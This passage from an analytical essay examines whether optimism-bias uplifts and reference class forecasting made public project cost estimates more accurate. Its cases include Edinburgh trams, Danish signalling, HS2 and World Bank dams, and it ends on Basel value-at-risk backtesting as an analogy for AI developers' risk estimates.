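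Several outside bodies reviewed the project. A team from the Office of Government Commerce, which ran the government's Gateway Reviews, endorsed the risk allowance in October 2007 and called TIE's processes for monitoring risk "impressive". TIE had a risk manager, a detailed register and regular meetings, so a review of its procedures would find little wrong. Flyvbjerg told the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry that independent reviews often add little because the reviewers use the same procedure and data as the project team.

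Arup and Transport Scotland questioned the numbers. TIE told Transport Scotland that the allowance came from its risk analysis and that the agency's advisers had agreed to it. In the final business case, TIE wrote that it had decided in consultation with Transport Scotland that no uplift was necessary. The Edinburgh Tram Inquiry found no formal record of approval, accepted an official's evidence that the agency had not endorsed the decision, and concluded that the business case was misleading.

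The typed-over spreadsheet was probably unusual, but much of the rest may not have been. Flyvbjerg and Budzier's expert opinion, which was not based on a count, was that TIE's approach to estimates, risk and optimism bias was generally similar to that of comparable projects at the time. Official guidance also encouraged some of the reductions. Under the 2003 Green Book, officials were to adjust for a project's unique characteristics and lower the uplift as their confidence in the estimate grew, and an optimistic sponsor could do both in good faith.

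### Denmark's signalling programme

In January 2009 the Danish parliament granted 23.6 billion kroner to Rail Net Denmark, the country's railway infrastructure manager, to replace all of its signalling. Rail Net Denmark had used reference class forecasting to set the budget. Themsen (2019) reports in *The processes of public megaproject cost estimation* that the programme went to plan at first. In November 2015 Rail Net Denmark announced that the work was harder than expected, and its chief executive, finance chief and programme director resigned soon afterwards. Over the next two years the new managers announced that they would spend the entire 4.3 billion kroner reserve, finish at least nine years late and reduce the programme's ambitions.

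Themsen, an accounting researcher at Copenhagen Business School, concludes that reference class forecasting did not counteract bias or produce an accurate estimate. He explains this using actor-network theory, which treats a cost estimate as the product of a network of people and objects, such as officials, consultants and forecasting tools. On this view, people have to select and simplify to produce any cost figure, so no estimate can be made without bias and attempts to eliminate it are futile.

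The programme's failure is good evidence against some advocates' strong claim that the method bypasses human judgement, but weak evidence about how accurate the method usually is. Even if every budget had exactly an 80% chance of being sufficient, one project in five would exceed its budget, and studying one such project could not show whether the cause was bad luck or a bad method.

Some of these outcomes are also better evidence about the estimate than others. A programme can spend its whole reserve without overrunning. The reduced ambitions are stronger evidence that the estimate was too low, since the original programme would presumably have cost more than the reduced one. The nine-year delay is a serious failure, but Themsen describes the method as a way of setting the cost budget, and a cost uplift doesn't make a schedule realistic.

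Several ordinary explanations fit the same facts. The reference class may have been a poor match for a signalling programme, the base estimate may have been unusually low, or the work may have turned out harder than anyone could have foreseen. Actor-network theory doesn't help to choose between them, because it doesn't predict the size or direction of the error. Even if every estimate is biased, forecasters can still use past results to correct the part of the bias that recurs, whatever produced it.

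Themsen's account of how officials worked with risk figures is more persuasive than his general theory. He followed the signalling programme for about five years and finished his doctoral thesis before its troubles became public, so hindsight did not shape his observations. *Risk Management in large Danish public capital investment programmes* (Themsen, 2014) describes the programme as the pilot for a new government requirement to manage risk that did not specify how. The transport ministry, which Denmark's national auditors had criticised for weak monitoring, wanted better oversight, while the finance ministry wanted to avoid another cost scandal. Project managers wanted a tool for thinking about their work and did not much mind if the risk figures rose. The finance ministry and the auditors saw a rise as a sign of trouble, and in such a situation a manager who records a new risk candidly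 can expect awkward questions.

Themsen also found that staff systematically left uncertainties they considered relevant out of the risk process because their tools could not represent them as acceptable risks. An uplift based on past results should be less vulnerable to this, since it includes the cost of whatever went wrong on earlier projects, whether or not anyone had listed it. But it is calculated only once, when the budget is set. Managers who then run the project from an incomplete list of risks may not notice an overrun coming.

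### Weakenings that people fear but have not documented

Flyvbjerg told the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry, as he had warned before, that project teams may spend a reserve simply because they have it. He suggested rewarding builders for staying within budget and making reserves hard to access, as the UK government does by holding part of the contingency for very expensive projects at the Treasury. He gave no example of a project that had wasted its reserve for that reason.

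The Danish programme looks like an example, but its reserve would also have run out if the work had really cost that much more. To know which happened, a researcher would need to compare similar projects with larger and smaller reserves. Something close to what was feared is documented in Edinburgh. TIE used its allowance to absorb price increases while the risks remained, committing the money before the problems it was meant to cover had arisen.

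Estimators might also lower the base estimate because they know an uplift will be added, but neither the Edinburgh nor the Danish evidence documents this. Mott MacDonald had seen sponsors set their estimates at the figure needed for approval, but that was before the UK required uplifts, so it is evidence of a motive to underestimate, not of a response to the rule. TIE's base estimate rose as its uplift shrank, which is the opposite of what lowering the base estimate would produce.

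This is only limited reassurance, because TIE had little reason to understate the base estimate when it could argue the uplift down from 44% to 24% and then to nothing. Sponsors would have more reason to do this under a fixed uplift like Denmark's, which they cannot negotiate. It would also be harder to detect than anything TIE did, because the business case would include the full required percentage and the only sign of a problem would be a base estimate that was low for the work involved.

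## Did the adjustments make cost estimates more accurate?

An uplift can remove the average error in a class of estimates without bringing individual estimates closer to actual costs. Suppose a ministry estimates ten projects at 100 each. Nine cost 100 and one costs 300, an average overrun of 20%. If the ministry adds 20% to its next ten estimates of 100 and costs follow the same pattern, its total budget of 1,200 will match the total cost. But nine estimates will now be too high, and the tenth will still be far too low.

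Most research on the British requirement concerns the average error, and the most direct test of it is Park's.

### Park's comparison of British and American projects

Park collected 39 large British transport projects that won government approval after the 2003 requirement and finished before 2019. They overran their budgets by 5% on average, after adjusting for inflation. For the period before the requirement, Park used the average overrun of 38% from Mott MacDonald's 50 projects, because the original files no longer existed. Departments discard such records after about six years.

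Park also studied 68 large American projects from the same years to account for general improvements in construction and estimating. Their sponsors set budgets by Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly draws random values for a project's costs and risks and adds them up.

| | UK | US |
|---|---|---|
| Projects | 39 | 68 |
| Intended chance of staying within budget | 50% | 70% |
| Share that stayed within budget | 62% | 53% |
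| Average overrun | 5.3% | 7.7% |
| Median overrun | −4.8% | 0% |
| Standard deviation | 40% | 27% |
| Largest overrun | 176% | 127% |

Park concludes that reference class forecasting worked as its advocates had promised, and that it reduced deliberate bias as well as honest optimism, as Kahneman had expected.

The American figures are good evidence that the simulations were overconfident. If every American budget had a 70% chance of holding, a result this poor would occur about twice in a thousand tries. The British figures are roughly what accurate budgets would produce. If each British budget had a 50% chance of holding, 24 or more of the 39 would hold about one time in ten.

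The evidence that British overruns were smaller than American ones is weaker. The unadjusted averages are too close to tell apart. But American budgets were supposed to be more cautious, so Park raised the British budgets to the 70% level before comparing them. This turned the average British overrun of 5.3% into an underrun of 4.7%, and Park reports that the difference between the countries was statistically significant (p = 0.03). However, the published averages and standard deviations give that value only in a one-sided test, which ignores the possibility that British projects did worse. A two-sided test gives about 0.06. Park also has no American figures from before 2003, so overruns in the two countries may already have differed before then.

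Cost outcomes varied more among British projects than among American ones. One British project overran by 176%, which accounted for 4.5 percentage points of the 5.3% average overrun. The other 38 overran by less than 1% on average. The British budgets were about right in total, but a minister still had little idea how far off any one of them might be.

### How much of the fall was the uplift itself?

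Park measured overruns from budgets that already included contingency. Mott MacDonald had measured them from the estimates in business cases, and sometimes couldn't tell whether those included contingency. This difference alone could produce a large fall in measured overruns, even if estimators were as optimistic as before. If a project has a base estimate of 100 and costs 138, it overruns by 38%. If its sponsor adds 31% to the same estimate, the budget is 131 and the overrun is 5%.

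That is what an uplift is for, so a government that wants realistic budgets can reasonably call it a success. But it isn't evidence that anyone became better at estimating. Park also doesn't separate the contingency from the base estimate, so the size of the effect is unknown.

Park's budgets also date from a late stage, when the government approved construction and the design was complete. Park acknowledges that much of the growth in costs happens before then. Eliasson followed 292 Swedish transport investments through successive national plans. When projects moved from early to late planning between one plan and the next, their estimated costs rose by 28% on average. Between the decision to go ahead and completion, costs rose by only about 7%. A researcher who started measuring at the go-ahead would therefore find an overrun close to Park's 5%, even though the projects had already become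 much more expensive.

The comparison with Park's figures is fairer for privately financed projects, because Mott MacDonald measured these from a later stage than the others. Their average overrun rose from 1% to 9%, though with 11 projects before and 8 after, the increase could easily be chance. Park suggests that private investors had little reason to understate costs in the first place, which left less to correct. But the large improvement appears only among the projects where the two studies' starting points differ most.

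The two samples also contain different kinds of project. Mott MacDonald's 50 projects included hospitals, prisons and software, while 35 of Park's 39 were roads. The closest match in the earlier study is standard civil engineering, but that class is based on only three road schemes. The reference class that Flyvbjerg compiled in 2004 is a better guide to how roads performed before the requirement. Of its 172 roads, 128 were British, and half of the 172 overran by no more than 15%. Compared with that figure, the improvement looks much smaller than a fall from 38% to 5%.

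Finally, Park could include only projects that were complete by 2019. A project approved in 2014 therefore had about five years to finish, compared with up to fifteen for one approved in 2004. This leaves out slow projects, which tend to have larger cost overruns in the Department for Transport's data. *Updating the evidence behind the optimism bias uplifts for transport appraisals* found overruns of about 13% for projects planned to last three years and about 30% for those planned to last ten, though the link was no longer statistically significant after accounting for project type. Most road projects are shorter, so the effect on Park's sample is probably modest.

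### Did estimators become less optimistic?

To find out, a researcher would compare final costs with base estimates for projects approved before and after 2003. In the 2020 update's data, 202 British roads overran their base estimates by 20% on average, and nine in ten cost more than estimated.

Park's 35 British roads overran by 4.7%. The two results are consistent if sponsors typically added about 15% to the base estimate. A road with a base estimate of £100 million would then have a budget of £115 million and cost £120 million, which is 20% above the estimate and about 4% above the budget. The 2004 guidance recommended adding 15% for an even chance of staying within budget. Park's result could therefore have occurred even if estimators hadn't improved.

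It doesn't rule out improvement either. The road data in the 2020 update go back to 1954, and many of the projects predate the requirement, so they could hide any improvement in estimates made after 2003. De Reyck and colleagues, who reviewed the update for the Department for Transport, called it a snapshot. They understood that the consultants had also studied changes over time and asked them to comment on any trend. They also wanted to see how forecasts made since 2004 compared with final costs, and suggested testing the method by deriving uplifts from some of the projects and using them to predict the costs of the rest.

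The size of the uplift needed now depends on whether base estimates are still as optimistic as they were. If they are, the old percentages are still needed. If estimators have learned to be less optimistic, the same percentages will make budgets too large, as may have happened in Denmark.

### Results from Denmark and Norway

Denmark introduced its fixed percentages in 2006. *PROGRAM DENMARK* (Svejvig, 2025) presents early figures from a group of Danish universities that compared final costs with budgets before and after the change. The group also compared these figures with results from Norway, where outside consultants review the estimates.

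| Projects | Number | Over budget | Average difference from budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danish roads, old system | 8 | 4 | +4% |
| Danish roads, fixed percentages | 10 | 0 | −42% |
| Norwegian roads | 9 | 3 | −4.5% |
| Danish railways, old system | 6 | 2 | −8% |
| Danish railways, fixed percentages | 12 | 1 | −24% |
| Norwegian railways | 9 | 1 | −5.4% |

Danish budgets became less accurate as cost estimates under the new system. Road budgets had been 4% too low on average, but under the new system the average road came in 42% below budget, leaving about a billion kroner unspent. Svejvig concludes that Denmark did better than Norway, which is true if the aim is to avoid exceeding the budget.

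The uplift explains only part of this. Suppose a road has a base estimate of 100, and parliament adds the 30% reserve for a budget of 130. If the road cost 104, as it would have under the old system, it would finish 20% below budget. A road that finishes 42% below budget costs only about 75, so the base estimate was also much too high. Estimators may have become more cautious. Contractors may also have bid low, since these roads began between 2009 and 2014, just after the financial crisis. Svejvig warns that the road and rail figures still need a lot of checking. He reports that Denmark now sets the reserve when parliament decides at 15% for roads and 30% for other projects.

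The Danish road projects also provide some of the best evidence on whether managers spend a reserve simply because they have it. If they did, costs would have risen towards the larger budgets, but this didn't happen. This may be because the transport ministry held most of the reserve itself.

Norwegian budgets were closer to final costs. Eliasson cites research by Odeck and colleagues, who found that introducing outside reviews radically reduced cost overruns, and later work by Welde and Klakegg that supports this finding. But Odeck also found that overruns fell after the Norwegian roads agency reorganised and made procurement more competitive, so the reviews may not explain all of the improvement.

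Norway also did well on large government software projects, for which Svejvig's data are more complete. Thirteen Norwegian projects overran by an average of 2%. In 2011, Denmark introduced a separate system for software, in which each project adds its own risk allowance instead of a fixed percentage. The eight large projects outside that system overran by an average of 110%, and the six within it by 80%. One of the six overran by 402%, and the other five by an average of about 16%.

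Eight of the 31 Norwegian road, railway and software projects (26%) exceeded their budgets, but Svejvig doesn't specify in the presentation which budgets these were. If they were the limits set at the 85% level, the reviewers were somewhat overconfident, because only about 15% of projects should exceed those. If they were the agencies' lower targets, the reviewers were too cautious, because about half of projects should exceed those.

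### The wider research

Cantarelli and colleagues reviewed 61 articles on reference class forecasting published between 2001 and 2025, and found generally positive results with important exceptions. In a study of 420 public buildings in Turkey, for example, the method improved forecasts of final cost. It worked best before the buildings had been designed. Once detailed designs existed, statistical models based on them were more accurate. For a long bridge in China, the corrected estimates were closer to the final cost than the original ones, and a study of the German railway project Stuttgart 21 also reported more accurate forecasts.

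Some studies found no benefit or mixed results. Fridgeirsson examined 110 transport projects in Iceland and saw no clear reason to adopt the method, because the roads agency's estimates were already fairly accurate. This is to be expected, since a reference class with small overruns produces a small uplift, but it is evidence against applying an uplift percentage from a country with larger errors.

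The review's main text describes the method as proven for the dismantling of nine American nuclear plants, but its summary table reports that traditional estimates were sometimes better at moderate levels of confidence. In Australia, costing individual risks performed better than combining reference class forecasting with a fixed contingency, though the sample was small. Themsen's study of the Danish signalling programme also reported a negative result.

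The positive studies are less impressive than they look because many are hindcasts, in which a researcher takes finished projects, applies an uplift to the original estimates, and checks whether the corrected figures are closer to the final costs. If the uplift comes from the same projects, the average error must shrink, just as adding 5 to numbers that are on average 5 too low must correct their average. A fairer hindcast uses earlier projects to predict later ones, but even that can't show how estimators behave when they know their figures will be corrected. Park studied real forecasts instead, arguing that hindcasts cover only projects that were approved, funded and completed, while the method is meant to correct bias about an uncertain future.

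Accuracy also depends on how closely the past projects resemble the new one. Batselier and Vanhoucke found that reference class forecasting beat a simulation and a method that extrapolates from a project's progress so far, but only when the past projects were similar enough. In a study of 52 projects, Servranckx and colleagues found that matching on more characteristics improved accuracy but left fewer cases, which made the results less reliable.

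Cantarelli and colleagues conclude that researchers still need to establish whether projects finish within their enlarged budgets. They worry in particular about compromises over the size of the uplift. If past projects imply an uplift of 68% but politicians will accept only 20%, the budget may be too small to cover the likely cost but still large enough to weaken spending discipline.

### Flyvbjerg and Love on the cause of overruns

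Researchers disagree about what an uplift corrects. In a 2018 article, the construction researchers Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui called some of Flyvbjerg's findings "fake news". They argued that costs rise mainly because projects are complex and their scope changes during planning, and that nobody had shown that delusion or deception was the cause. Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues replied in *Five things you should know about cost overrun* (2018), listing fourteen statistical errors that they said their critics had made.

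Part of the dispute is over which budget to measure overruns from. Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui preferred the budget at the time of the construction contract, which usually gives a smaller overrun. Flyvbjerg and colleagues use the budget at the decision to build, because they want to know whether the people who approved the project had accurate information. That is the better baseline for judging an uplift, since an estimate made after the decision can't have informed it. Even when measured from the contract, 55 of the 58 Australian projects in Love's own 2012 study overran.

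The deeper disagreement is about whether planners should have foreseen the problems. Flyvbjerg and colleagues accept that changes in scope, bad ground and bad weather raise costs, but don't regard them as root causes. They argue that planners know such things happen but keep underestimating them, and that this repeated underestimation is the bias. They also argue that honest mistakes would make estimates too high about as often as too low, whereas 86% of the transport projects in their data cost more than estimated, and costs across all the projects were on average 28% above the estimates.

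Their most direct evidence of deception comes from interviews that the American planning scholar Martin Wachs held in the 1980s with forecasters who had repeatedly revised their figures until their superiors were satisfied. One had lowered the cost estimate and raised the passenger forecast to help a local politician win a federal grant. When the project disappointed, the politician blamed the staff's forecast. These accounts show that deception happens, but not how much of the average overrun it explains.

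Love and others have replied that estimators are sometimes too pessimistic, and that large projects rely on teams whose members may correct one another, whereas psychologists' experiments tested individuals. In 2022 Love, Lavagnon Ika and Jeffrey Pinto proposed that error and bias both contribute. The review of 61 articles has authors from both sides of the debate. Cantarelli co-wrote the 2018 reply with Flyvbjerg, and Pinto has written with Love.

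An uplift can work whether cost estimates are too low because of honest optimism or deception. If the cause is optimism, a percentage based on past projects should stay accurate until estimators learn from it. The base estimates also need independent checks if the cause is deception.

If Love is right about complexity and scope, the uplift is accurate only when new projects are as complex as the old ones and change as much. The uplift may also include the cost of deliberate additions as if it were forecasting error. If a town adds two stations to a planned railway, for example, the extra cost appears in the data as an overrun. De Reyck and colleagues recommend sending projects back to the first approval stage when their scope changes significantly. Planners would then make a new base estimate, and future uplifts would be smaller and more reliable because they would not have to cover large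 changes of plan.

The final costs of past projects include the cost of any surprises that arose. Love and colleagues' further objection, that past data can capture known risks but not genuine surprises, is therefore too strong. It holds when the next surprise is larger than any in the reference class, or of a different kind.

### Overruns from selection alone

Eliasson and Fosgerau reject the claim that honest mistakes would balance out. Let X be the true net benefit of a proposed project and Y the forecast of it. Across all proposals the forecasts are right on average, so the expected value of Y − X is zero. The government builds projects whose forecasts exceed some threshold c. Among proposals with the same true value, those with flattering errors are more likely to pass, so for the projects it builds:

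E(Y − X | Y > c) > 0

Forecasts for the approved projects are too favourable on average, even though nobody was biased. This is also true when other considerations influence the decision, as long as a more favourable forecast makes approval more likely.

Eliasson and Fosgerau also derive a prediction that researchers could test using only completed projects. If forecasting errors add to or subtract from the true value, then the better a project turns out, the smaller its average forecasting error should be. Finding this pattern would be evidence of selection, but it wouldn't rule out optimism, because optimism that varied between estimators could produce the same pattern.

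The argument implies that the right uplift depends on which projects it is applied to. In the earlier example, a ministry built the two projects that looked cheapest out of five that would each cost 100, and overran by 18%. If it had added 18% to all five estimates, it would have chosen the same two and budgeted the correct 200. But the average estimate for the five would have risen from 100, which was correct, to 118. An uplift calculated from completed projects therefore suits the budget for the projects a ministry builds, but is too high for the full list of proposals.

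The percentage also depends on how selective the ministry is. Eliasson and Fosgerau prove that a higher selection threshold produces a larger average error. If the ministry in the example could afford only one project, it would choose the one estimated at 80 and pay 100, an overrun of 25%. The 18% uplift it had learned from building two projects would then be too small, even though its estimators had not changed.

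## Did the adjustments change which projects were approved?

An uplift can change a decision mainly by lowering the benefit-cost ratio, which is a project's expected benefits divided by its expected costs. A project with benefits of 250 and costs of 100 has a ratio of 2.5. A 44% uplift raises the costs to 144 and lowers the ratio to 1.74. British officials rate a ratio above 2 as high value for money, 1.5 to 2 as medium, and 1 to 1.5 as low (Moran and Shreedhar 2024, *HS2 reveals the pervasiveness of optimism bias in government decision making*). The uplift therefore moves this project from high to medium.

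A project needs an initial ratio above 2.88 to stay above 2 after a 44% uplift. If a ministry funds only high-value projects, the uplift changes its decision only on projects with initial ratios between 2 and 2.88.

Adding the same percentage to every project's estimated cost divides every benefit-cost ratio by the same number, so the ranking doesn't change. But a ministry that funds projects in order until its money runs out will stop sooner. With a budget of 1,000, it can approve ten projects estimated at 100 each, but only six at 144. If the projects actually cost 144 each, a ministry that approved ten will run out of money before finishing them.

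The ranking can change if different types of project have different uplifts. Suppose a road has a benefit-cost ratio of 2.0 and a railway 2.1. The British uplifts at the final stage are 20% for roads and 30% for rail, which lower the ratios to 1.67 and 1.62 and put the road ahead. A uniform uplift can also reorder projects if officials rank them by benefits minus costs. A project with benefits of 500 and costs of 340 has a net benefit of 160, compared with 150 for the project in the first example. A 44% uplift on both reduces its net benefit to 10 and the other project's to 106.

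### HS2

HS2 was originally planned as a high-speed railway linking London with Birmingham, Manchester and Leeds. In *HS2*, a report for the British think tank the Institute for Government, Tetlow and Shearer (2021) calculate that the railway's estimated cost rose from £48 billion in 2011 to more than £125 billion in 2020, both in 2021 prices. Some of the increase came from changes to the plan, such as a longer tunnel through the Chiltern hills, which the government agreed to while the HS2 bill was going through parliament.

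According to Moran and Shreedhar, the officials who appraised HS2 followed the Treasury's method of starting with the highest uplift and reducing it as they dealt with risks. Moran and Shreedhar argue that this let optimism back into the estimate, and that even the highest uplift would have been too small. The estimate for the main civil engineering works rose from £5.75 billion to £10.67 billion by 2020, an 85% increase, while the Treasury's highest uplift for civil engineering is 66%.

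The same is true of the whole railway. If the £48 billion estimate included no uplift, adding 66% would have raised it to only £80 billion. If it already included an uplift, the estimate without it was further still from the 2020 figure.

As costs rose, the benefit-cost ratio fell from 2.5 in 2012 to 1.5 in 2020, on the border between medium and low value. A 67% uplift to the 2012 costs would have produced the same fall. So when ministers formally ordered construction to begin in April 2020, the ratio was about what a severe correction would have produced in 2012.

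A ratio of 1.5 might have mattered more in 2012. Tetlow and Shearer point out that the initial decision on a major project is especially important because abandoning the project once it is under way is expensive and politically damaging. In July 2021 the Institute for Government brought together 15 civil servants, academics and other experts, many of whom had worked on HS2 or scrutinised it, to discuss what had gone wrong. Some thought politicians were drawn to "splashy announcements" of large projects without fully considering the evidence, and one warned against assuming that decisions depend only on the business case. Successive governments of different parties supported HS2.

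The way the government organised the work also limited how much a higher cost estimate could affect the decision. It set up a company, HS2 Ltd, to make the case for a high-speed line, while the Department for Transport considered the main alternatives separately. As a result, nobody seriously compared HS2 on equal terms with widening the M1 motorway or gradually improving existing railways. An uplift is more likely to change a decision if ministers have another option that looks better once the costs are corrected.

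The ratio also fell less than the rise in costs would suggest. If the benefits had stayed the same, costs 2.6 times as high would have reduced a ratio of 2.5 to just under 1. The two sets of figures aren't fully comparable, because the ratio discounts future costs and benefits, but the estimated benefits or other parts of the calculation must have changed too. This shows that a cost uplift controls only part of the ratio, though it isn't evidence of manipulation.

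The government's 2013 economic case for HS2 tested how sensitive the benefit-cost ratio was to optimism about operating costs. Even with a 41% uplift to those costs, the ratio was unlikely to fall below 1. Moran and Shreedhar object that testing a range of assumptions is no substitute for a correction, because a systematic bias affects every estimate in the range.

The government scaled HS2 back significantly in 2023, after its cost estimates had been rising for more than a decade. An uplift is supposed to reveal likely costs before work begins. The railway is unfinished, so it has no final cost to compare with any of the estimates.

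### How much ministers rely on the ratio

An uplift that lowers a project's benefit-cost ratio can affect its approval only if decision-makers take the ratio into account. Tetlow and Shearer report that British governments approve projects with low ratios, and that earlier research by the Institute for Government found only a weak relationship between ratios and approvals in Sweden, Germany and the Netherlands. The Swedish finding also matters for Eliasson and Fosgerau's argument that selection alone could explain many overruns, because their simulation picked the 100 Swedish schemes with the best apparent ratios. If ministers rely less on ratios than the simulation assumed, selection will produce smaller overruns than it did in the simulation.

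By contrast, HM Treasury's *Green Book Review 2025* (2025) cites a 2020 review that found British government decisions were often "heavily reliant" on benefit-cost ratios. People consulted in 2025, many of them from local and regional government, complained that projects could get money only if their ratio was above an arbitrary threshold, such as 1 or 2.

Both accounts could be right if officials use ratios to screen ordinary proposals while ministers make exceptions for large projects they want. In that case, uplifts would have stopped some local roads and tram lines without affecting HS2. Where officials required a ratio of at least 2, for example, a 44% uplift would have ruled out every scheme with an original ratio between 2 and 2.88.

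Such cases are hard to identify from outside. A researcher would need the ratio with and without the uplift, and the reasons for the decision. A sponsor who gives up on a project early may never submit a business case. HM Treasury acknowledged that because so few business cases were public, it was difficult to show whether ratios favoured London and the south-east or whether any such bias affected spending. The government began consistently publishing business cases for major projects only after the 2025 review.

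Sponsors and funders seem to have expected corrections to affect approval. The risk manager of Edinburgh's tram company feared that a larger allowance would alarm funders, but the company avoided adding one, so we can't tell from this case whether funders would have refused to pay. In a study of Uganda's Bujagali dam, summarised by Cantarelli and colleagues, reference class forecasting gave a more reliable cost estimate, but the researchers warned that the extra contingency could deter funding agencies.

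HM Treasury has since told officials to give benefit-cost ratios less weight, mainly because local leaders argued that the appraisal system held back investment outside London and the south-east. The 2025 review found no conclusive evidence that the method itself was biased. Another concern was that thresholds encourage sponsors to spend disproportionate time finding benefits they can put a money value on. If an uplift cuts a project's ratio from 2.5 to 1.74, the sponsor can get it back above 2 by finding another 15% in benefits.

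The follow-up report, HM Treasury's *Green Book Review 2025* (2026), describes the rules in the new Green Book published that February. Officials should not reject a proposal simply because its ratio is below a particular value. A project with a ratio below 1 can still be good value if it has large benefits that nobody can price, such as lower security risks. Officials may use ratios only to compare ways of meeting the same objective, not to rank projects with different objectives. The Treasury expects the changes to influence decisions about Northern Powerhouse Rail, a planned set of railway improvements in the north of England.

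Departments must still add an uplift, but it is now less likely to stop a project, because officials are no longer supposed to reject one when its benefit-cost ratio falls below a threshold. The uplift can still affect the choice between two ways of meeting the same objective, for instance if a new railway has a larger uplift than a road improvement. It can also lead to rigorous scrutiny, which the new Green Book requires for proposals with relatively low ratios. Ministers make the final decision, and HM Treasury says they take political considerations into account.

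A proposed cut to the discount rate could offset part of the effect of uplifts on long-lived projects such as railways. Two academics who reviewed the rate for the Treasury recommended lowering it from 3.5% to 3%. A benefit thirty years away would then count for about 16% more, while construction costs in the first few years would hardly change. The lower rate may well be justified, but it would raise the benefit-cost ratios that uplifts reduce. As of June 2026 the Treasury had not decided whether to accept the recommendation.

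### When a cost correction stops good projects

Even if uplifts did change which projects were approved, the decisions might not improve. Jenkins, Olasehinde-Williams and Baurzhan (2022), in *Is there a net economic loss from employing reference class forecasting*, examined 57 World Bank-financed hydropower projects built between 1975 and 2015. They estimated which dams the Bank would have rejected if it had corrected the cost estimates using past overruns, then used the dams' actual results to estimate what rejecting them would have gained or lost.

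The correction would have stopped some dams whose costs turned out to exceed their benefits. It would also have stopped some worthwhile ones, and the benefits lost from these were larger than the losses avoided. The World Bank would therefore have done better without the correction. (Cantarelli and colleagues describe the study as if planners had really used reference class forecasting on these dams, but it is a calculation of what would have happened if they had.)

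The reason is that the dams' benefits had been underestimated even more than their costs. *A Test of Hirschman's Hiding Hand Principle in World Bank-Financed Hydropower Projects* (Olasehinde-Williams and Jenkins, 2023), a companion study by two of the same researchers, found that costs averaged 1.55 times the estimate and benefits 1.81 times across the 43 dams with complete records. If a dam has forecast benefits of 140 and forecast costs of 100, adding 55% to the costs brings them to 155, and the World Bank rejects the dam. But if the benefits also exceed their forecast by the average 81%, they will be 253, and the dam is well worth building. Correcting only the costs made the forecast worse because the two original errors had partly cancelled out.

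Of the 43 dams, 23 overran their cost estimates by more than 10%. Fourteen of these still produced more benefits than costs, for a combined net gain of $11.3 billion in 2016 prices. The other nine lost $2.3 billion. Olasehinde-Williams and Jenkins also cite earlier research on the Chukha dam in Bhutan, whose benefits exceeded its costs even though unexpected geological problems pushed costs 159% above the estimate.

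These sums show that a cost overrun is a poor guide to whether a dam was worth building, but they don't measure the effect of an uplift. A funder doesn't know in advance which dams will overrun. An uplift stops the dams whose forecast benefits are only slightly above their forecast costs, and these may not be the ones that would overrun. In the study of all 57 dams, Jenkins and colleagues found that errors in a dam's estimated net value were closely related to errors in its estimated benefits and only weakly related to errors in its estimated costs. Correcting only the costs therefore does little to separate good dams from bad ones.

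The World Bank's dams were also good investments on the whole. Baurzhan and Olasehinde-Williams calculated that the dams earned a real return of 15.4% a year, or 17.3% counting environmental benefits. If most of the projects a funder approves are worthwhile, a stricter test is likely to reject more good ones than bad ones. Baurzhan and Olasehinde-Williams still recommended that planners allow for overruns in their contingency plans.

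Olasehinde-Williams and Jenkins interpret the results using the economist Albert Hirschman's 1967 argument that planners underestimate both the difficulties ahead and their own ability to overcome them. If planners had foreseen the difficulties, they would never have started some projects that turned out well. Olasehinde-Williams and Jenkins credit the $11.3 billion gain to the ingenuity of project managers. The figures don't establish this, because a dam whose forecast benefits are three times its costs can run 50% over budget and still be worthwhile without any ingenuity.

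The size of the benefits is also uncertain. The researchers valued each dam's electricity at what it would have cost to generate the same amount from fossil fuels, so a dam could exceed its forecast just because fuel became more expensive. They inferred the forecast benefits from the rates of return in the World Bank's appraisals but calculated the actual benefits from the electricity supplied, and some of the gap may come from this difference in method. On the other hand, they left out benefits such as irrigation and flood control. They also warn that the World Bank probably appraises projects more carefully than most funders do, and that poorly appraised dams could have larger overruns and disappointing benefits.

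Elsewhere, benefits more often fall short. In *The Cost-Benefit Fallacy*, Flyvbjerg and Bester (2021) tested cost and benefit estimates for public investments, using what they describe as the largest dataset of its kind. They found cost overruns and benefit shortfalls, and concluded that these errors seriously distort how governments allocate money. The Department for Transport's consultants found that costs on British and foreign railways averaged 30% above the estimate, and passenger numbers on new lines averaged 25% below. The table applies the average errors for dams and railways to a project with a forecast ratio of 1.4, assuming that a railway's benefits are proportional to its passenger numbers.

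| | Dam | Railway |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast ratio | 1.40 | 1.40 |
| Ratio after correcting costs only | 0.90 | 1.08 |
| Ratio after correcting costs and benefits | 1.63 | 0.81 |

A funder that approves any project with a ratio above 1 would reject a good dam and build a bad railway if it corrected only the costs, whereas with no correction it would at least have built the dam.

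## What happened when other industries checked their own risk estimates against events?

Unlike project sponsors, who estimate costs, AI developers estimate rare harms from their own products. Banks, NASA and the nuclear industry have also had to estimate how likely their own activities were to go badly wrong, and they too had reasons to prefer low figures. People later compared all three sets of estimates with events, but only bank regulators required a correction based on the comparison.

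### The Basel backtesting rule

Banks must hold capital, which is shareholder funding that can absorb losses. Since the late 1990s, regulators have let large banks use their own models to calculate how much capital they need for their trading. The model produces a value-at-risk, a loss that the bank should exceed on only 1 trading day in 100. A lower value-at-risk lets a bank hold less capital, so banks have a reason to underestimate it.

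International regulators responded with a test set out in the Basel Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996). Every quarter, they count the days on which a bank lost more than its value-at-risk over the past year, or about 250 trading days. An accurate model should produce two or three of these "exceptions". The bank's capital requirement is its ten-day value-at-risk times a multiplier, which is three plus a penalty.

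| Exceptions in 250 days | Added to the multiplier of 3 | Chance that an accurate model has at least this many |
|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | 0 | – |
| 5 | 0.40 | 10.8% |
| 6 | 0.50 | 4.1% |
| 7 | 0.65 | 1.4% |
| 8 | 0.75 | 0.4% |
| 9 | 0.85 | 0.1% |
| 10 or more | 1.00 | Below 0.1% |

Suppose a bank's ten-day value-at-risk is $100 million, so it must hold three times that, or $300 million. It then has five exceptions in 250 trading days, so losses exceeded its estimate on 2% of days instead of 1%. If losses follow a normal distribution, the loss exceeded on 1% of days is about 1.14 times the loss exceeded on 2%, so the bank's estimates should have been about 14% higher. Raising the multiplier from 3 to 3.4 corrects for this, and the bank must now hold $340 million. The Basel Committee noted that the increase would need to be larger if extreme losses were more common than a normal distribution implies.

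In the current version, set out in the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, banks apply a starting multiplier of 1.5 to a different measure of loss. Five exceptions raise the multiplier to 1.7 and ten raise it to 2.0, so the proportional increases are almost the same as in the earlier version.

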